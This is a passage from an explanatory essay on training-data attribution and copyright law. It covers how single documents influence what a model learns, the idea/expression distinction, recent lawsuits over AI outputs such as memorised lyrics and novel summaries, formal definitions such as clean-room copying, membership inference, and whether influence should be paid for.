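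On the second, each document has a 50% chance of teaching the model the fact completely and otherwise has no effect. P(k) is then the share of training runs in which at least one document succeeds, and in each of those runs the first to succeed is the single source. Of the earlier figures, 0.031 is now the chance that a given document is the only one that would have succeeded, and 0.194 is the chance that it is the first to succeed in a random order.

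Gradual and all-or-nothing learning produce the same averages over many retrained models, but the individual models differ. If learning is gradual, every model gives the right year with probability 0.969, whereas if it is all or nothing, about 97% of the models always give the right year and 3% never do. Real learning is probably closer to gradual. When Chang and colleagues trained their finished model for one more step on a sentence that stated a fact, the probability of the answer rose by only about half a percentage point on average.

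If so, the graded view is right about influence, and an experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues supports it by showing that a single example can have a small but real effect. They trained a small network on data about concrete, removing one example at a time. The results varied so much between training runs that the effect of a removal was hard to see, but the averages over many runs differed slightly, and their method could predict those differences.

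Detecting a drop of 0.031 at three standard errors would take about 185 models trained with the document and 185 trained without it, given the standard deviation of 0.1 between runs assumed earlier. With 100 documents instead of five, the equal share is still 0.01, but the effect of removing one falls to about 10⁻³⁰, which no experiment could detect.

The contribution looks larger on a logarithmic scale of the chance of error. Each document halves that chance, so it contributes the same amount however many others there are. Log-odds behave in much the same way when the probability of a right answer is high, which may be part of why they helped on CATT. But the fifth document only raises the odds of a right answer from 15 to 1 to 31 to 1, which hardly changes what the model writes.

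The view that provenance is undefined is right if the question is which single document a common idea came from. When five interchangeable documents state the idea, there is no basis for choosing one. A ranking will still put one of them first, because of its length, its phrasing or its place in the training order. It would be more useful to report how many documents state the idea and what happens when all of them are removed. If only one document contains the idea, the distinction between a single source and a group disappears, because removing that document removes the whole group.

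## Idea and expression in copyright law

Copyright protects the way a work expresses its ideas, but anyone may use the ideas themselves. Even if a model repeats an idea that appears in only one training document, that document's author usually has no legal claim over the model. Content attribution traces ideas to their sources, so much of what it finds is material that copyright does not protect.

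### Where the rule comes from

The US Supreme Court established the rule in *Baker v. Selden* (1880). Charles Selden had written a book about a bookkeeping system, with blank ledger forms for using it. Baker sold account books that worked in a similar way but arranged the columns differently. The Court held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation of the system but not the system itself, which only a patent could protect.

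Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however an author describes it. Article 9(2) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, makes the same distinction between expressions and ideas for member countries. The rule is easy to apply in a case like the JavaScript function that helped a model learn to compute slopes. The function's author may have a copyright in the code, but copyright doesn't protect the formula.

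Ideas are harder to separate from expression in fiction. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Nichols claimed that the film *The Cohens and the Kellys* copied her play *Abie's Irish Rose*. In both works a Jewish and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, a grandchild arrives and the families make up. Judge Learned Hand observed that people can describe a play in increasingly general terms, leaving out more of its incidents each time, until only the theme or the title remains. Protection ends somewhere in that series of descriptions. If copyright covered only the literal text, he wrote, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". But if it covered the most general description, one author could own every play about feuding families. Hand decided that what the two works shared was free to use, and doubted that anyone could fix a general boundary.

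In *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal*, Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues (2024) describe how American courts remove further material before comparing two works. Under the *merger* doctrine, an expression loses protection if there are hardly any other ways to express the same idea. Courts also exclude *scènes à faire*, stock elements that any work of a certain kind is likely to contain, such as a car chase in a police thriller. Copyright never protects facts, and it doesn't protect overused phrases either. One court allowed a company to copy "You've Got to Stand for Something" from a song because the line had become a cliché.

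### Copying in fact and substantial similarity

A plaintiff with a valid copyright must also prove that the defendant actually copied the work and that the copy is substantially similar to it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware stated these requirements in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a dispute over legal summaries used to train a rival search tool.

Plaintiffs rarely have a witness to the copying, so courts usually infer it from similarities between the works and from access, meaning the defendant had a reasonable chance to see the original. Cohen (2026) points out in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that the law allows people to create a substantially similar work independently.

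Federal courts in New York normally use the "ordinary observer" test to judge substantial similarity. Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY* explains that two works are substantially similar under this test if a lay reader would overlook their differences and conclude that one came from the other. When a work mixes protected and unprotected elements, the courts apply a stricter "more discerning observer" test and compare only the protected elements.

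Separating idea from expression takes a lot of reading. In *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney*, a recent case that did not involve AI, an unpublished novelist sued the author of the *Crave* series of paranormal romances. According to the SDNY Blog, Judge Colleen McMahon read over 6,000 pages in eight weeks and wrote a 157-page opinion. She explained that anyone may use the trope of lovers from opposing factions who die, but that *Romeo and Juliet* and *West Side Story* are specific expressions of it. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) reports that the defendants won because the two writers' books shared only tropes and stock scenes.

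Training-data attribution is relevant to copying in fact, since a document that influenced an output must have reached the model somehow. But it often isn't necessary. OpenAI (2026) accepts, for the purposes of its summary judgment motion against a group of book authors, that it trained some models on at least one of their books. Attribution would be more useful against a developer that keeps its training data secret, but then the plaintiff would lack the data and parameters that gradient methods require.

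A low influence score for a work doesn't rule out copying from it. Cravath (2024) notes that a model could learn a novel's plot from reviews and summaries without being trained on the novel. The influence would then be attributed to the reviews, although the plot is still the novelist's. American law generally treats copying through an intermediary as copying, as long as the result still contains protected expression.

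### One output at several levels

The string measurement can be divided up according to Hand's levels of abstraction. Suppose a model writes a story y. Let T be all the stories with the same theme, O those in T with the same plot outline, and D those in O with the same detailed events and characters. Each set contains the next, so:

**log p(y) = log P(T) + log P(O, given T) + log P(D, given O) + log P(y, given D)**

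A document's influence on the exact string is the sum of its influences on these four terms. The scores below are invented:

| Term | Novel with the same events | Novel in the same genre | Chronicle in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outline, given the theme | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Detailed events, given the outline | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact wording, given the events | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
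| **Exact string (total)** | **2.5** | **1.2** | **3.0** |

Measuring the probability of the string ranks the chronicle first because of its style, which copyright doesn't protect. Measuring the probability of the theme ranks the genre novel first, but copyright doesn't protect themes either. The outline measurement, which is the sum of the first two rows, still ranks the genre novel first, by 0.9 to 0.5. The first novel comes out on top, with 2.0, only when the measurement covers the set of stories with the same detailed events.

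So a content measurement could target the middle level, where much of the protected expression in fiction lies. Someone would still have to decide what belongs in D, which means drawing the boundary that Hand thought nobody could fix. The measurement would also be difficult to estimate, because a model hardly ever repeats a detailed plot by chance.

Substantial similarity compares two texts, whereas influence relates a document to a model's behaviour, so even a good estimate of influence would not measure substantial similarity. A genre novel could have a large influence on a generated story that shares none of the novel's protected expression, and a novel that was never in the training data could closely resemble the same story by coincidence.

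Three kinds of output show how far the law and the measurements diverge:

| Output | String measurement | Content measurement | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| A song's lyrics, word for word | Bears directly on what the model reproduced | Also credits texts with the same content in other words | Infringes unless an exception applies |
| A detailed summary of a novel | Mostly reflects how the summary is phrased | Credits the novel, but also reviews and other summaries | May infringe |
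| A restated fact | Favours pages with similar phrasing | Credits pages that supplied the fact | Does not infringe |

### Lyrics repeated word for word

In November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA argued OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and the chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple requests. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its outputs and in the model, and to pay damages, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). The court also rejected OpenAI's defence that a German exception for text and data mining covered the memorised lyrics.

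Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a finding that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the model will reproduce the whole passage about 13% of the time. At 0.3 per token, the chance would be about 1 in 10¹⁰⁵. The string measurement therefore suits this case well in one respect, because a very high probability for a long and distinctive passage is strong evidence of memorisation.

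The gradient of that probability is much less useful for finding the source, because the factor 1 − p gives almost no weight to tokens a model has learned very well, such as these. A method that uses only the final parameters could therefore rank the song below unrelated text, while a simple text search would find it immediately.

OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, as MME (2026) reports. The case may eventually reach the European Court of Justice.

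Long verbatim passages seem to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's expert searched a sample from 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the authors' 212 books and found 14 matches, 12 of them no longer than 32 words. The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which gave the model a passage from a book and told it to continue. The longest match was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the novel. The 14 matches don't show how often a model reproduces a book when someone asks about it, because most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with these books. But their rarity explains why so much of the dispute over outputs concerns summaries.

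### A novel retold in new words

In October 2025, federal judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's summaries infringed their copyrights. He relied on outputs about George R. R. Martin's novels, including a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes his conclusion that one summary captured the novel's tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". He concluded that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel even though it left out many of the book's twists.

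The ruling is a clear example of potential infringement without copied wording. A string measurement of the summary would mostly reflect how reviewers and encyclopedia editors write about novels. A content measurement would better detect that the story came from Martin, but could give more credit to the pages that had already summarised it.

Matthew Sag, a law professor, called Stein's decision a "fundamental assault" on the distinction between idea and expression. In beSpacific's *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, he warns that it would make thousands of Wikipedia articles about fiction suspect. His concern has some basis, since stock themes are not protected and a work's "tone and feel" is very vague. But detailed retellings could infringe long before ChatGPT. In 1993 the federal appeals court in New York held that a book infringed by recounting episodes of *Twin Peaks* in detail.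 Stein's decision was preliminary. He did not find that OpenAI had infringed, and he left open whether fair use, which permits some copying without permission, would protect the summaries.

That question is still open. Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the main issues without a trial, and he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). By late November both sides had filed their final briefs, but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing (Authors Guild, 2026, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*).

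The decision may not settle the status of summaries. OpenAI argues that any claim about a particular output requires its own analysis, and that the court can rule on training without that analysis. Two California courts found in 2025 that training on books was fair use, although one treated pirated copies differently. *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, notes that neither case included a claim about infringing outputs.

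OpenAI also describes the summaries as "factual recitations" of plot and character, which is doubtful for a novel because its author invented the events. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the New York appeals court rejected a similar argument about a book of 643 trivia questions on the sitcom *Seinfeld*. The court treated the events in an episode as the writers' creative expression rather than as facts about the world. OpenAI's stronger argument is that nobody would read a short summary instead of a 576-page novel, which matters for fair use even if the summary is substantially similar to the novel.

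### A restated fact

A model that answers "Cars have used the Harrow Bridge since 1932" does not infringe the local history from which it learned the date, because the wording is different and copyright does not protect facts. Even the history's own wording may have little protection if it states the date plainly, since there are only a few short ways to do so. If the bridge existed only in a novel, the date would be the novelist's invention rather than a fact, but copying one date would still be too little to infringe.

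In April 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) applied this principle to news, holding that the chatbot's abridgments of articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting were not substantially similar to the originals. Six months later, Stein distinguished those abridgments from the summaries of Martin's novels because the abridgments merely repeated unprotected elements such as facts, and differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure.

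A later ruling was less favourable to an AI developer. News and magazine publishers sued Cohere over what they called "substitutive summaries". Cohere argued that its model had put facts into new sentences, but in November 2025 Judge McMahon allowed the claim to proceed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's Denial of Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2025) notes that 50 of the publishers' 75 examples were verbatim copies of articles. Miller Johnson (2025) adds that some of the outputs allegedly contained whole copied paragraphs. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that restating news in entirely new words can infringe.

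A content measurement might identify the sources of a news summary and a plot summary equally well. The two summaries differ legally because a reporter discovers events and a novelist makes them up, but an influence score does not reflect that difference.

### Mathematical versions of the rule

Cohen defines conditions under which someone can use a model without accidentally infringing. One function in the definitions gives the set of works substantially similar to a given work, and another gives that work's unprotected ideas. Cohen doesn't try to compute either function. The proofs work for any reasonable choice of these functions, so judges and juries can continue to decide which works are substantially similar and which ideas are unprotected.

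An earlier definition, *near access-freeness*, compares the real model with a "safe" model trained without access to a copyrighted work c. For a given prompt, it requires:

**P(real model produces a copy of c) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(safe model produces a copy of c)**

A "copy" here means anything substantially similar to c. If k is 3 and the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a copy, the real model's chance is at most eight in a billion.

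Cohen proves that a model can satisfy this condition and still reproduce a training document verbatim. In one construction, the prompt contains only the work's unprotected ideas, and the model uses them to look up the text. Separating the two functions therefore matters, because a request made up entirely of free ideas can produce an answer made up entirely of protected expression. The bound also applies to only one prompt at a time, so a user could recover a work bit by bit with a series of prompts.

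Cohen's alternative borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers build a product without seeing a competitor's version:

1. Remove the copyrighted work c from the training data, along with everything derived from it.
2. Train a model on what remains.
3. Consider a user who would have at most a small probability β of producing a copy of c with this model.
4. Require that the same user have at most a probability κ of copying with the real model.

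A user who pastes in half a novel and asks for the rest may fail the condition in step 3, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover them. Someone who asks for a story about lovers from feuding families would probably pass. The first step resembles the removal test that Liang and Lu use to define dependence on a work, but it also removes derivatives of the work, so one copy can't hide the model's dependence on another.

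Cohen also proves that *differentially private* training satisfies the requirement if the data meet a strict deduplication condition. Differential privacy limits how much any single training document can change the model's behaviour. Without deduplication, a famous novel could still have a large effect through thousands of excerpts and retellings, even if the effect of each one stayed within the limit. Removing them all would require a record of which works derive from which others, which Cohen acknowledges is a serious practical limitation.

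Cohen cites a proposal by Livni and colleagues for deciding when an algorithm must credit its inputs. Under this proposal, a differentially private algorithm never has to credit any of them. A model trained this way could therefore learn a great deal from its training data as a whole without having to credit any particular author.

Hacohen and colleagues address how to identify the generic elements of a work. Models are more likely to produce elements that occur often in their training data, so they propose using this tendency to measure how common an element is. They demonstrate the approach on GPT-2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Courts could then give narrow protection to common elements and broader protection to rare ones.

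An element can be common because many authors used it independently or because many people quoted one author. Frodo Baggins and his magic ring appear in thousands of documents, such as reviews and fan sites, but that doesn't make him a stock character. OpenAI acknowledges in its brief that nothing in pretraining lets a model distinguish common features of language from passages that recur because a copyrighted work is popular. A useful measure of genericity would have to count independent uses instead of documents, and a model's probabilities don't reflect that difference.

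### Evidence that a model trained on a work

Plaintiffs who can't inspect the training data may turn to *membership inference*, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether it was trained on a particular text. Most of these tests depend on the probability of the exact text, so they have the same weakness as the string measurement. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) investigates what happens if a developer paraphrases its data before training.

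Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on text from five sources, including Wikipedia and scientific articles. They trained other copies of the model on versions of the text rewritten by language models. For each passage of prose, they generated three paraphrases and chose the one that best kept the meaning while sharing few words with the original. They then applied nine membership tests, using the original text as the query. The tests detected the unmodified training data to some extent but did much worse after paraphrasing, even though the models remained similarly useful. They conclude that membership tests are not sufficient evidence on their own.

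This conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment has two weak points. The researchers judged whether a paraphrase kept the original's meaning partly by comparing features from a sparse autoencoder, and these features can respond to particular words. They also studied fine-tuning, where a model sees each text several times. Membership tests already do poorly on pretraining data, so paraphrasing might make less difference there.

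A membership test that survived paraphrasing by responding only to content could flag a novel as training data when the model had trained only on reviews of it. Content measurements have the same limitation when used as evidence of copying. To show that a model used a particular text, a plaintiff needs a detail that other texts with the same content lack, such as a distinctive phrase, an invented name or a mistake.

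### Whether influence deserves payment

The authors suing OpenAI don't have to prove that any book influenced any output, because their September 2026 motion concerns pirating books and copying them for training. A company copies a book when it downloads the file, whatever the model later learns from it. Payment for influence is disputed because many people think authors are owed something even when an output contains none of their expression.

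The most developed legal argument for this view concerns market harm. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered a model that can write endless biographies after training on copyrighted ones. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson might keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose sales, and fewer people would write them. The generated books could cause this harm without copying any sentences or structure. Meta won because the plaintiffs had not provided enough evidence of this harm, but the judge thought other authors might succeed. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the authors against OpenAI, adds that companies already buy licences for training data, so unlicensed training also deprives authors of that income.

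OpenAI argues that copyright has never protected authors from competition by new works that don't infringe. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls the harm from "market dilution" speculative and collective, and therefore a poor fit for a system of individual rights. He also argues that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. These arguments rest on the principle that ideas should be free because authors need them to write anything at all. Shakespeare took the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* from a poem by Arthur Brooke, and would have had to pay for it under a rule that charged for influence.

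Supporters of payment can reply that a person who reads a few thousand books in a lifetime is a poor precedent for a company that copies millions to build a product. This is a good reason to reconsider who should share in the profits, but a weaker reason to make ideas property, because a rule that gave the first author control over an idea would also bind human writers unless legislators limited it to AI.

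Attribution scores would also be a poor way to calculate compensation for market harm. A biographer whose book had no measurable influence could lose as many sales as one whose book had a lot, since both compete with the same many new biographies. Influence can also be high where there is no obvious harm. In the rewriting test by Wang and colleagues, a band's biography ranked in the top 0.1% for a story about a violinist, although hardly anyone would have read the story instead of the biography.

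Payment per idea would also mean that anyone could earn more by publishing extra copies of a common fact. The money for the Harrow date might go to pages that copied it instead of the newspaper that first reported it.

Authors could be paid without any tracing. Many European countries charge a levy on copying devices or blank media and distribute the money through collecting societies, without finding out who copied what. A similar levy on AI companies would leave ideas free for anyone to use. Legislators would still have to decide who deserves a share, but they could base it on sales, library loans or the use of a work in training, all of which are easier to establish than the work's influence on a particular sentence.
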